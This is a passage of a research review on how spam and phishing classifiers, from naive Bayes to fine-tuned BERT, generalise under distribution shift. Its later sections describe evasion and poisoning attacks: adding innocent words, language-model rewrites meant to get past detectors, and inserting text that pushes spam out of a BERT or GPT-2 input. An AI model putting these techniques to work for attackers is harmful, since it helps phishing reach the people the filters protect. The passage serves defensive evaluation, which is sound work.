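For 100 + 20 modulo 113, the correct answer, c, is 7. Then a + b − c is 113, the angle is exactly k full turns, and the cosine is 1. The network adds up the cosines for five values of k. A wrong answer that scores well for one value of k usually scores worse for the others.

Because the researchers knew the rule, they could measure when the network learned it. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output at different points in training and checked how much worse it did on the training pairs. During its first 1,400 passes through the data, the network mostly memorised and did not yet use these frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400 passes, removing them hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more, so it was gradually switching to the rule even though its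 performance on test pairs had not improved. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. But Power and colleagues got their million-step result without weight decay, perhaps because they calculated each update from a random part of the data, which adds noise that can have a similar effect. With enough training data, grokking disappeared and the networks improved on training and test pairs together.

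Other researchers soon showed that grokking is not limited to arithmetic or to neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in other methods, including linear regression.

Networks that learned modular multiplication had seemed to use a messier method than networks that learned addition, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they turn multiplication into addition. Every non-zero remainder modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two remainders means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) shows grokking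 and a similar use of angles in a network that generates images of the answers.

Grokking shows that training can replace memorised answers with a general rule, but it is weak evidence about how networks handle distribution shift. The missing entries were random cells from the same table as the training entries, so they were in-distribution. Modular arithmetic also has an exact rule for the network to find, while spam classification probably does not.

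### Transformers as n-gram models

Short fragments of text can also account for many of a language model's predictions. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on children's stories and compared its predictions with rules based on counts from the same stories. Each rule uses up to seven of the preceding tokens, and it can keep a token, drop it, or accept any token in its place. For example, after "Roxy loved to", the transformer predicted "play", and so did a rule that accepted any token in place of "Roxy" and counted what came after "loved to".

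For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule's most likely next token matched the transformer's 79% of the time on the stories and 68% of the time in a similar test on Wikipedia. These figures overstate how much the transformer resembles an n-gram model, because he chose the best of several hundred rules after seeing each prediction. Nguyen notes that choosing rules this way describes the predictions without explaining them. Stupid backoff, a single fixed rule, is a fairer comparison, and it matched 56.7% of the time on the stories.

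The match with n-grams also changes during training. Nguyen found that his transformer first resembled rules with short contexts and later moved towards longer ones. Michaelov and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 for models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two non-transformer designs. Word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity of meaning together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words. This share peaked early in training and then fell, but it stayed at or above half after the earliest steps. Larger models moved further from short n-grams, though even they gave common words more probability than the five-word counts would predict.

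Transformers can also learn something like backoff from the text they are currently processing. An induction head is a circuit that finds earlier places in the text where the latest tokens occurred and predicts whatever followed them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proved that it can also give weight to partial matches, whereas earlier analyses treated it as counting only exact ones. Suppose the context is two tokens long and each matching token multiplies the weight by e², or about 7.4. A full match then counts about 55 times as much as no match, and a one-token match counts about 7.4 times as much. A marker at the start of the text can add a constant to every count, much like add-one smoothing. Transformers trained on artificial sequences for the paper learned both methods.

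Counting may even work better than a neural network when the context is short. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) compared transformers with a new kind of n-gram model with the same number of parameters and the same amount of training. The n-gram model predicted better from short contexts, while the deeper transformers did better with long ones.

### Far from the training data

Researchers have found two patterns in a network's output for inputs far outside the range of its training data. In one, the output keeps changing along a straight line, and in the other it approaches a constant.

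*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, each unit eventually stays either on or off, so the network's output changes at a constant rate. The researchers found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. For example, if a network learns y = x² from values of x between −1 and 1 and then continues with the curve's slope at x = 1, it will predict 5 at x = 3 instead of 9.

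Their proof covers two-layer networks that are infinitely wide and trained with squared error, but they found the same behaviour in experiments across many depths, widths and training settings. They also showed that a network can extrapolate correctly when the true rule is linear, provided the training data cover every direction. If camels appear only in deserts in the training data, for example, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may extrapolate wrongly. In a classifier, a score that keeps growing pushes the probability towards 0 or 1, so the network can make extremely confident predictions about inputs unlike its training data.

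*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that outputs often approach a constant instead. This constant is usually close to the best guess the network could make without any input. For a spam filter trained to give accurate probabilities, that guess is the share of spam in the training data. T3 shows how this could happen in the miniature network. None of T3's tokens contributes anything, so only the constant in the final layer is left, and the output is 50%. Two of the four training messages are spam, so 50% is also the best guess without any input.

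The two findings are compatible because an input can be unusual in different ways. The straight-line result applies when a ReLU network's input numbers grow far beyond their training range, such as when a sensor reading is ten times larger than any in the training data. Text rarely produces such large numbers, because the tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and transformers usually rescale their internal numbers between layers. Unfamiliar text seems more likely to make the output drift towards a constant, since it may not activate the features that the final layer uses. But it can still strongly activate the wrong features.

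Drifting towards a constant does not protect a filter against new spam. If 32% of the training mail was spam, the filter's estimated probability of spam for unfamiliar messages would tend towards 32%. With a threshold of 50%, it would deliver them, just as Graham's filter delivers spam containing only new words.

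## How do the three compare when they face the same shift?

To compare systems fairly, researchers must train them on the same messages and test them on the same shift. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this for seven language datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. Pretrained transformers such as BERT lost much less accuracy than older neural networks and models based on word counts, although larger transformers were not always more robust. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that many earlier tests used shifts that were too easy. On BOSS, their benchmark of 20 datasets, fine-tuned models did better in-distribution, while large language models given only a few examples in the prompt did better out-of-distribution.

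Recent tests on phishing email show that a classifier built on a neural network's embeddings can fail as badly as one built on word counts when the legitimate mail changes.

### Five classifiers and one change of mail

In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) consider an organisation, such as a hospital, that has no labelled legitimate mail of its own because privacy rules make it hard to collect. It therefore uses public collections both to train a phishing detector and to set its threshold. To imitate this, the researchers used phishing emails from the Nazario collection (2004 to 2007) and legitimate emails from SpamAssassin (2002). They set each detector's threshold so that 1% of held-out legitimate emails from SpamAssassin scored above it, then tested the detectors on DataPhish 2025, a recent collection, after removing emails that closely resembled the training data.

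They compared these classifiers:

- **Word-frequency classifier.** This is an n-gram model. It counts single words and word pairs, gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection, and learns how strongly each one indicates phishing.
- **Embedding classifier.** It learns the same kind of weights for the 1,536 numbers in a neural network's embedding of the email.
- **Two-class nearest neighbour.** It compares embeddings, and subtracts an email's similarity to stored legitimate mail from its similarity to stored phishing.
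- **Phishing-only word table.** This lookup table stores only phishing and compares word frequencies.
- **CyberCane.** This lookup table also stores only phishing, but it compares embeddings and adds a few hand-written rules.

CyberCane first finds the three stored phishing emails most similar to the new one and calculates

n = 0.65 × highest similarity + 0.35 × mean of the three similarities

With similarities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, n is 0.765. The rules check for signs such as urgent language, requests for passwords and shortened links, and give a value p of 0, 0.6 or 1. The final score is the larger of n and 0.7n + 0.3p, so the rules can raise a score but never lower it. Here, p = 1 raises the score to 0.836, while p = 0.6 leaves it at 0.765. The rules made little difference in the tests.

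### False positives on new legitimate mail

The table gives averages over five random splits of the data. The "old mail" columns are for test emails from the same collections as the training data.

| | False positives, old mail | Recall, old mail | False positives, new mail | Recall, new mail | AUROC, new mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.9% | 99.9% | 22.9% | 98.2% | 0.977 |
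| Embedding classifier | 1.2% | 99.9% | 20.2% | 99.7% | 0.984 |
| Two-class nearest neighbour | 1.1% | 99.9% | 22.5% | 100.0% | 0.989 |
| Phishing-only word table | not reported | not reported | 4.5% | 79.8% | 0.960 |
| CyberCane | 1.1% | 98.0% | 5.4% | 86.4% | 0.954 |

On old mail, every classifier with a reported result flagged close to the intended 1% of legitimate emails. On new mail, the first three flagged more than 20%. When the researchers raised the threshold above the score of every held-out legitimate email, these three still flagged at least 8.9% of the new ones. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only about 400 held-out legitimate emails, so a 1% threshold depends on the scores of about four of them.

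The false positive rate depended on whether the score used legitimate mail, and hardly changed when embeddings replaced word frequencies. A classifier that learns from both classes treats the typical features of its legitimate training mail as evidence that a message is legitimate. New legitimate mail lacks many of those features, so its phishing scores rise. A table that stores only phishing avoids this, because legitimate training mail affects only its threshold. Hakim and colleagues suggest that phishing also varies less between organisations than legitimate mail does, since a single campaign reaches many inboxes.

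The phishing-only tables had lower recall in exchange, and here the embeddings did help, with CyberCane catching 86.4% of the phishing compared with 79.8% for the word table. The choice of network also matters. With a smaller embedding model that an organisation can run on its own computers, CyberCane's false positive rate fell to 0.6% and its recall to 60.8%.

Hakim and colleagues also tested a variant that splits each email into passages of about 500 characters, similar to the short samples Sarafijanovic and colleagues took for their digests. The variant scores the whole email and each passage for phishing, then uses the highest score. It halved the false positive rate to 2.7% but reduced recall to 82.0%, and it made phishing harder to hide among innocent text.

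The source of the legitimate training mail made more difference than the choice between words and embeddings:

| Source of legitimate training mail | Word-frequency classifier | Embedding classifier | CyberCane |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS, broad mailing-list traffic | 8.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| SpamAssassin | 22.9% | 20.2% | 5.4% |
| Ling-Spam, one linguistics mailing list | 71.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% |

These are false positive rates on the new mail, again with thresholds meant to give 1%. Androutsopoulos and colleagues measured a precision of 99% for naive Bayes on Ling-Spam. A classifier that learns what legitimate mail looks like from one linguistics list will flag most ordinary email. When the methods were trained on DataPhish and tested on the older collections, none averaged a false positive rate above 1%.

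Large language models not trained on any of these collections avoided most of the problem. Hakim and colleagues asked two of them for the probability that each email was phishing. With a threshold set on SpamAssassin, gpt-oss-120b flagged 0.7% of the new legitimate mail but caught only 56.4% of the phishing. Llama 3.3 70B, with a fixed threshold, caught 83.7% and flagged 0.2%, a better result than any in the first table. Llama took 4.6 seconds per email, compared with 0.2 for CyberCane on local hardware, and the organisation had to send it the text with personal details removed. Both models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

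### Ranking failure and threshold failure

A classifier can make too many errors on new mail in two ways. In a ranking failure, phishing no longer scores reliably above legitimate mail, so no threshold works well. In a threshold failure, phishing still scores above legitimate mail, but the scores have shifted and the old threshold no longer fits. Suppose old legitimate emails score between 0 and 0.2, phishing scores above 0.7, and the threshold is 0.2. If new legitimate emails are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, the filter flags three-quarters of them, even though every phishing email still scores higher and so the AUROC is 1.

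Hakim and colleagues attribute the false positives to threshold failure, because the AUROC on new mail stayed between 0.977 and 0.989 for the three classifiers that learned from both classes. This seems to explain the false positives, but the ranking also got worse. The researchers used the labels of the new mail, which a real organisation would not have, to find thresholds that flagged exactly 1% of its legitimate emails. With those thresholds, the word-frequency classifier caught 67.8% of the phishing and the embedding classifier 65.7%. When trained on DataPhish itself, the same two methods caught 85.7% and 93.6%, with false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.6%. The test emails differed slightly between the two cases, but the gap is large. It doesn't show up in AUROC, which averages over all pairs of emails, because a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring legitimate emails.

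AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing a system here. CyberCane had the lowest AUROC in the first table but one of the lowest false positive rates.

The same pattern appears in detectors of AI-generated text. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained network similar to BERT, to distinguish human from machine writing. They trained it on nine of a collection's ten subject areas at a time and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.934, yet the detector rated 60.4% of the human texts at least 95% likely to be machine-written. The AUROC could still be high because it measures how well the detector ranks texts, and most machine texts scored even higher.

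The detector also ranked texts less accurately at low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught an average of 58.8% of machine texts in the unfamiliar areas, compared with 80.1% when the training data covered all ten areas. When Shen and colleagues trained a detector on academic peer reviews and tested it on the ten-area collection, the AUROC was only 0.533, hardly better than guessing, so changing the threshold could not have made that detector useful.

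*Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails* (Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea, 2026) reports a purer case of threshold failure. Its classifiers used 17 measures of style, such as sentence length and politeness, to distinguish phishing emails written by people from those written by one language model. When the test emails came from a different language model, the average F1 score fell by 28.0 percentage points, but the AUROC stayed above 0.96 for every pair of models. Resetting the thresholds on labelled examples reduced the drop to 4.0 points. All the emails were phishing, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a filter would protect an inbox.

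### Phishing rewritten by language models

In the CyberCane test, both the phishing and the legitimate messages differed from the old mail. To separate the two changes, Hakim and colleagues ran another test entirely within DataPhish, which contains a human-written version of each email and three rewrites by language models. They trained on human-written emails and tested on rewritten phishing whose originals were not in the training data. The legitimate mail came from the same distribution in training and testing. As a control, they also tested on new human-written phishing.

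| | Recall, human-written phishing | Recall, rewritten phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| Embedding classifier | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| Two-class nearest neighbour | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Phishing-only word table | 44.0% | 27.2% |
| CyberCane | 87.6% | 87.7% |

No classifier flagged more than 1.2% of the legitimate mail, so the many false positives in the earlier test came from the change in legitimate mail. Rewriting hurt only the phishing-only word table, which was already weak on new human-written phishing because it needs a stored email with much the same wording to recognize a phishing email.

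The word-frequency classifier lost nothing because it does not need to match a whole email. Although n-gram models cannot connect "free prize" with "complimentary gift", a paraphrase of an email of ordinary length usually contains enough words that the classifier has already learned from a large training set. If a rewrite replaces "verify your account" with "confirm your account details", the word "account" remains, and "confirm" probably occurs in other phishing emails in the training data. T4 is much harder because the small corpus has only four training messages.

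An earlier study, *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. It used GPT-4o to rewrite phishing emails and then tested Gmail's spam filter, two other widely used filters, three classifiers based on word counts, and five language models. Gmail's F1 score fell from 96.8% to 88.8%.

The published error counts appear to have swapped labels. They list 573 correctly identified phishing emails for Gmail in every condition, although the phishing was the only part that changed. The figures make sense if 573 is the number of legitimate emails that Gmail delivered. On that reading, Gmail's F1 score fell slightly further, to 87.0%, and the filters missed the following numbers of phishing emails out of 600:

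| | Original emails | Rewritten from an instruction | Rewritten from an instruction and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 |
| Support vector machine | 45 | 67 | 179 |

Rewriting phishing emails also made the language models miss more of them. On a set of 400 emails, GPT-4 missed 5 of the originals and 47 of those rewritten with the help of examples, while Gemini missed 11 of the originals and 124 of the rewritten ones.

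The two studies most likely disagree because they used different kinds of rewriting. DataPhish's rewrites are paraphrases that keep the original content. Afane and colleagues told GPT-4o to write emails that would get past phishing detectors. They also told it to avoid urgent language, deadlines and sums of money, and to greet the recipient by name. In one of the examples they supplied, the original email threatens to block the recipient's account within 24 hours, and the rewritten version only mentions that an upgrade is available. This removes evidence of phishing as well as changing the wording, so a careful human reader would also find the new version less suspicious.

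This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study rewrote the same emails in both ways. The training data also differed, and nobody outside the companies knows what Gmail and Proofpoint were trained on. The rewritten emails could still be distinguished from legitimate mail. When Afane and colleagues added rewritten phishing to the training data, the three word-count classifiers' accuracy on such emails rose by 10 to 13 percentage points.

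### Near-copies in the test data

DataPhish's rewrites also make a random split misleading, because different versions of the same email end up in the training and test sets. If 70% of the emails go into training, the chance that all three other versions of a test email are left out is about 0.3³, or 3%. Hakim and colleagues found this problem in an earlier version of their own work, where 2,211 of 2,300 test emails (96%) had another version in the training data.

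This is test-set leakage, in which the training data contain information about the test examples that the classifier would not have in real use. The earlier system, which compared each email with stored ones, caught 99.7% of the phishing emails that had another version in the training data. Its recall on emails without one was 82.1%, although there were only 89 of these. The overall figure of 99.1% therefore mostly measured how well the system recognised emails it had already stored in another form. The Filipino dataset in the gzip dispute was a more extreme case, because its training and test examples were identical.

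Leakage can also occur between collections. About 600 of the 900 phishing emails in a typical DataPhish test set belonged to families with at least one version that nearly duplicated an email in the older Nazario collection. Much of the phishing is the same in both collections, so a test that trains on Nazario and evaluates on DataPhish is less independent than it seems.

To prevent this, the researchers grouped all versions of an email with any other near-duplicates and assigned each group entirely to training or testing. The 12,300 emails formed only 2,699 groups. Leakage matters especially when comparing systems, because it most helps those that work by finding a similar stored message.

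### AURA and the results it cites

Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*, report a much smaller loss under distribution shift. Their system first estimates the probability p of spam from the links in an email, then measures how uncertain that estimate is:

U = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

U is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. If U is below 0.5 (p below about 11% or above about 89%), AURA classifies the email from its links alone. Otherwise, a small version of BERT also processes the text, and AURA averages the two probabilities. Emails without links go straight to BERT.

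| | In-distribution F1 | F1, Nazario phishing 2015–2025 | F1, spam-trap mail 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 0.549 | 0.459 | 0.334 |
| Text network only | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| AURA | 0.986 | 0.950 | 0.944 |

AURA's score and the text network's both fell by about four points under the shift, so combining links and text improved the results but did not reduce the drop. Within the Nazario set, recall was 99.3% for phishing from 2017 and 91.3% for 2025. Berjawi and colleagues suggest that language models are making recent phishing harder to detect, but they did not test this.

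AURA's results do not show how many false alarms it would produce at a company whose mail it had never processed. In both of its shifted test sets, all the legitimate mail came from Enron. One of its eight training collections, TREC 2005, on which Bratko and colleagues tested compression filters, also contains legitimate mail to Enron employees. AURA's researchers removed duplicates among the training collections but do not describe checking for duplicates between those collections and the test sets. So although the spam and phishing were new to AURA, the legitimate mail was at least partly familiar.

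Berjawi and colleagues compare AURA's drop in performance with larger drops in other studies, including those Afane and colleagues measured for Gmail and SpamAssassin. Afane and colleagues tested those filters on emails rewritten to evade detection, but AURA was not tested on such emails. Berjawi and colleagues also cite Misra and Rayz (2022), who tested a fine-tuned BERT on emails from a different source. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, for which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, fell from 0.94 to 0.72. As Berjawi and colleagues acknowledge, this result uses a different measure and different emails. It therefore cannot show that AURA is more robust.

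*Meta-learner-based frameworks for interpretable email spam detection* (Kshirsagar, Rathi and Ryan, 2025) reports the largest performance loss that Berjawi and colleagues cite. Its system combined only five classifiers, all based on word counts. Berjawi and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a combination of ten models, including five deep networks that the paper excluded. The system's AUROC was 0.9991 on the mail from Enron and a 2007 collection. On 2,000 unseen emails, it ranked spam above legitimate mail much less reliably, with an AUROC of 0.7605, and its threshold also failed, flagging 629 of the 1,000 legitimate emails.

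These 2,000 emails are an odd test, however. Some are artificial, they average 14 words or other tokens each, and the whole collection uses just 174 distinct tokens. Kshirsagar and colleagues defend the result by arguing that missing spam is worse than flagging a legitimate email, which is hard to accept when the filter discards more than half of a user's real mail.

Neural networks also differ from one another. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned three language models to detect phishing and found that generalisation depended strongly on the model. Gemma 2 9B reached an F1 score above 91%, but only when its training data covered a wide range of styles. This agrees with the CyberCane results, in which a broader source of legitimate mail reduced every system's false positives.

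### Results by kind of change

In the table below, "M" marks a measured result. The other entries follow from how each system works or from the small corpus. None of the studies above tested recombination separately. The figures for paraphrase and new legitimate mail come from Hakim and colleagues. The paraphrase figures are recall on phishing rewritten without removing its content, with recall on human-written phishing in brackets. The figures for new legitimate mail are false positive rates after training on SpamAssassin, with thresholds meant to give 1%. The respelling measurements come from the earlier work on Nilsimsa digests, text-message phishing and typos in exam questions, so they are not comparable with one another.

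| Change | Exact-match table | Spam-only table, similar wording | N-gram model, words | Neural network | Spam-only table, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | catches it | catches it | usually catches it | usually catches it | catches it |
| Recombination | misses it | catches it if enough words match | usually catches it | usually catches it | usually catches it |
| Respelling | misses it | M: digests match until about 20% of characters change | M: F1 falls by 95% or more under heavy respelling | M, exam questions only: typos in 5% of words cost 5 to 16 points of accuracy | probably weakened |
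| Paraphrase | misses it | M: 27.2% (44.0%) | M: 91.7% (89.8%) | M: 92.6% (91.6%) | M: 87.7% (87.6%) |
| New legitimate mail | delivers it | M: 4.5% | M: 22.9% | M: 20.2% | M: 5.4% |

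## What happens when spammers change their messages to beat the filter?

A spammer can look for a message that the filter misses and then send it many times. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of the possible wordings of an offer. A spammer who tries 100 of them at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If he then sends that one to a million people, the filter catches none of the copies, even though its recall over all wordings is still 99%. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), a security company's analysis of malicious email, reports that attackers appear to use AI to test which wordings get past defences.

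Methods for keeping up with drift do not solve this problem. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that these methods allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

### A game with costs

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. The filter loses a little when it misses spam and much more when it blocks legitimate mail. The sender gains when spam gets through, but each change to the message reduces that gain, since a heavily altered advertisement no longer sells the product.

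Against naive Bayes, the sender can calculate his best move. Let the gap be the amount by which a message's log-odds of spam exceed the threshold. He looks for the cheapest set of changes that satisfies

total reduction in log-odds ≥ gap

and makes those changes only if they cost less than he gains from delivery. In the tests, the gain was large enough to pay for 20 added or replaced words.

The adjusted filter works backwards from this calculation. For each message x′ it receives, it estimates

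P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

where the sum covers every original spam message x that the sender would have turned into x′. It includes x′ itself if he would have sent that message unchanged. A message that falls just below the old threshold because of a few very innocent words therefore gets a higher probability of being spam, since a sender who minimises his costs would produce exactly such a message.

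Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, the linguistics mailing-list collection, which contains 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of these the filters missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| What the sender could do | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
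| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Naive Bayes missed every spam message once the sender could add 20 words, while the adjusted filter did as well as if the messages had not been changed, without blocking more legitimate mail. The adjusted filter recovered less when the sender used synonyms, perhaps because swapping in a synonym removes evidence of spam that adding words leaves in place.

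These results depend on the assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, and that the sender knows the filter's exact word probabilities but believes the filter has not been adjusted. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that such complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess. The adjusted filter's success mostly shows how well a filter can undo a method of disguise that its designer already knows.

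In another test, the two sides took turns, and the sender learned a new model of the filter each round. In the word-adding version, the game never settled. After the sender added certain innocent words to his spam, the next filter stopped treating them as innocent, so he switched to others. The first words then disappeared from spam, the filter treated them as innocent again, and he could reuse them two rounds later.

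### Adding innocent words

The small corpus shows why added words work so well against naive Bayes. The filter gives T2, "claim your free pills now", odds of spam of 27 to 1, or 4.77 as a base-2 logarithm. Suppose the spammer adds "the meeting is at noon". "Noon" occurs twice in the legitimate training messages and never in the spam, so it contributes −1.46. The other four words contribute −0.88 each. The new total is

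4.77 − 1.46 − (4 × 0.88) = −0.21

The odds that the message is spam are now 0.86 to 1, so the filter delivers it. "Free" and "pills" count as much toward spam as before, but because the filter adds up the evidence from every word, enough innocent words can cancel any amount of it. Targeted additions also defeated Nilsimsa digests and compression filters, which also combine evidence from the whole message.

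Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer would need to add to a message to get it past realistic filters. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on mail that other users received in the first week of May. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, also known as logistic regression. Both add up a weight for each word, but maximum entropy training sets all the weights together to fit the labels. They set both filters' thresholds to give a false positive rate of 10%, which is high, though they attributed part of it to users' labelling errors. When the rate was set to 5%, the filters were easier to evade.

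Without feedback, a spammer has to guess which words the filter treats as innocent. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because a lot of spam already contained random words. Words common in ordinary English worked, but a spammer needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. Words common in public text and rare in spam worked much better. With feedback, the spammer can send test messages to find out which words help. The table gives the estimated number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

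| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in public text, rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Feedback, taking the first words that help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Feedback, searching for the strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The figures without feedback somewhat overstate what a spammer could do, because they come from the best of four word collections for each filter, and a spammer without feedback would not know which collection to use. News articles gave the 112 words for naive Bayes, but a spammer using the list from the same articles needed 735 words to beat the maximum entropy filter. Getting feedback requires many test messages. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 reasonable for someone sending 10 million emails, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

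The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unmodified mail, but it was easier to evade for a spammer who could test which messages got through. It gave some words very large weights. Adding the one word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail provided 63% of the score change a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights, the spammer had to add 60% to 100% more words, but still fewer than against naive Bayes.

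Frequent retraining was the only effective defence they found. Words found through feedback cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on a few thousand messages that included modified spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. However, the spammer in this test kept using the same list of 1,000 words. A real spammer could search for new ones, so the result depends on whether the spammer or the filter adapts faster.

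### Scoring parts of a message separately

If the weakness is that innocent words can cancel suspicious ones, a filter could score them separately. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tested this idea. Multiple-instance learning treats an email as a collection of parts and calls it spam if at least one part is spam. If the parts have spam probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

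P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

For example, if one part has a probability of 90% and another 5%, the combined probability is 1 − 0.10 × 0.95, or 90.5%. Adding more innocent text to the second part can't bring the combined probability below 90%.

Jorgensen and colleagues compared several ways of dividing a message. The simplest cuts it in half. The most successful, called split-term, separates words that were more typical of spam in the training data, words that were more typical of legitimate mail, and neutral words. They divided 36,674 emails into eleven periods, trained on each period and tested on the next. They inserted up to 500 innocent words into half of the test spam. They fixed precision at 90% and compared recall.

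With 500 added words, split-term's recall fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%, while logistic regression's fell from 98.6% to 56.7% and naive Bayes's from 98.4% to 50.0%. Only half of the spam contained added words, so naive Bayes missed about as many messages as the researchers had modified. Cutting messages in half helped less, with recall falling to 67.3%. That method's recall fell to 50.6% when the researchers spread the added words through the message instead of putting them at the end, because both halves then contained plenty of innocent words.

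A filter could avoid the problem by ignoring every word that suggests legitimate mail. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this too, and added words had no effect, but recall never exceeded about 76%. Evidence that a message is legitimate makes a filter more accurate on ordinary mail but gives spammers something to imitate. The phishing-only tables in the CyberCane tests had a similar tradeoff.

In an extreme test, the researchers assumed that the spammer knew the training data and the 500 words the filter used, and added every innocent word among them to every spam message. Split-term did best, but its recall was about 74% and its precision about 77%, so nearly a quarter of the messages it flagged were legitimate. The researchers considered every filter defeated for practical purposes.

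### Poisoning the training data

Spammers can also exploit retraining, because they write some of the new training data. In a poisoning attack, someone sends messages meant to damage the next version of the filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied messages filled with ordinary words. When users correctly label these messages as spam, SpamBayes, a widely used filter based partly on Graham's ideas, learns to treat the ordinary words as suspicious. When such messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was larger than the 1% suggests, because each message was very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together. Nelson and colleagues could detect them by training with and without each new message and rejecting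 those that caused many more errors on other mail. This defense did not work against messages designed to block one particular legitimate email.

### Do neural filters escape the problem?

A neural network does not have to give each word a fixed weight, so in principle it could learn that mentioning a meeting does not make an offer of free pills legitimate, though it is not guaranteed to. The miniature network gave T4, the "complimentary gift" message, an 85% probability of spam. If the spammer adds "the meeting is at noon", the two averages become 0.13 and 0.15, the score falls from 1.75 to −0.23, and the probability of spam falls to 44%. This network averages its embeddings, so innocent words cancel suspicious ones much as they do in naive Bayes.

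Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested larger networks by fine-tuning BERT and GPT-2 on two email collections, Enron and Ling-Spam. They used a separate classifier based on word counts to find words typical of legitimate mail, 11 for Enron and 23 for Ling-Spam, and inserted them into spam, either as a list or as sentences. The table shows the share of spam the networks missed. The ranges cover both networks, two lengths of training, and both forms of inserted text.

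| Position of the inserted text | Enron | Ling-Spam |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted text | 1–4% | 0–11% |
| At the start | 100% | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 27–53% | 31–52% |
| After the second sentence | 11–26% | 10–38% |
| After the third sentence | 4–13% | 12–21% |
| At the end | 1–5% | 4–12% |

The position of the inserted words may have mattered because Tang and Li cut every message to its first 32 tokens, which is perhaps two dozen ordinary words and fewer rare ones. The inserted words include unusual names such as "enrononline", which a tokenizer splits into several pieces. When placed at the start, they probably filled most or all of the 32 tokens and pushed the spam out of the input. This explanation is simpler than Tang and Li's suggestion that text at the start of an email influences how the network interprets the rest.

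This would explain why text at the end had so little effect, since in most emails it would fall after the cut. It also fits the similar results for the two networks better than Tang and Li's explanation does. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so early words can influence later ones but not the reverse. In BERT, every token can influence every other, so there is less reason for the start to matter more.

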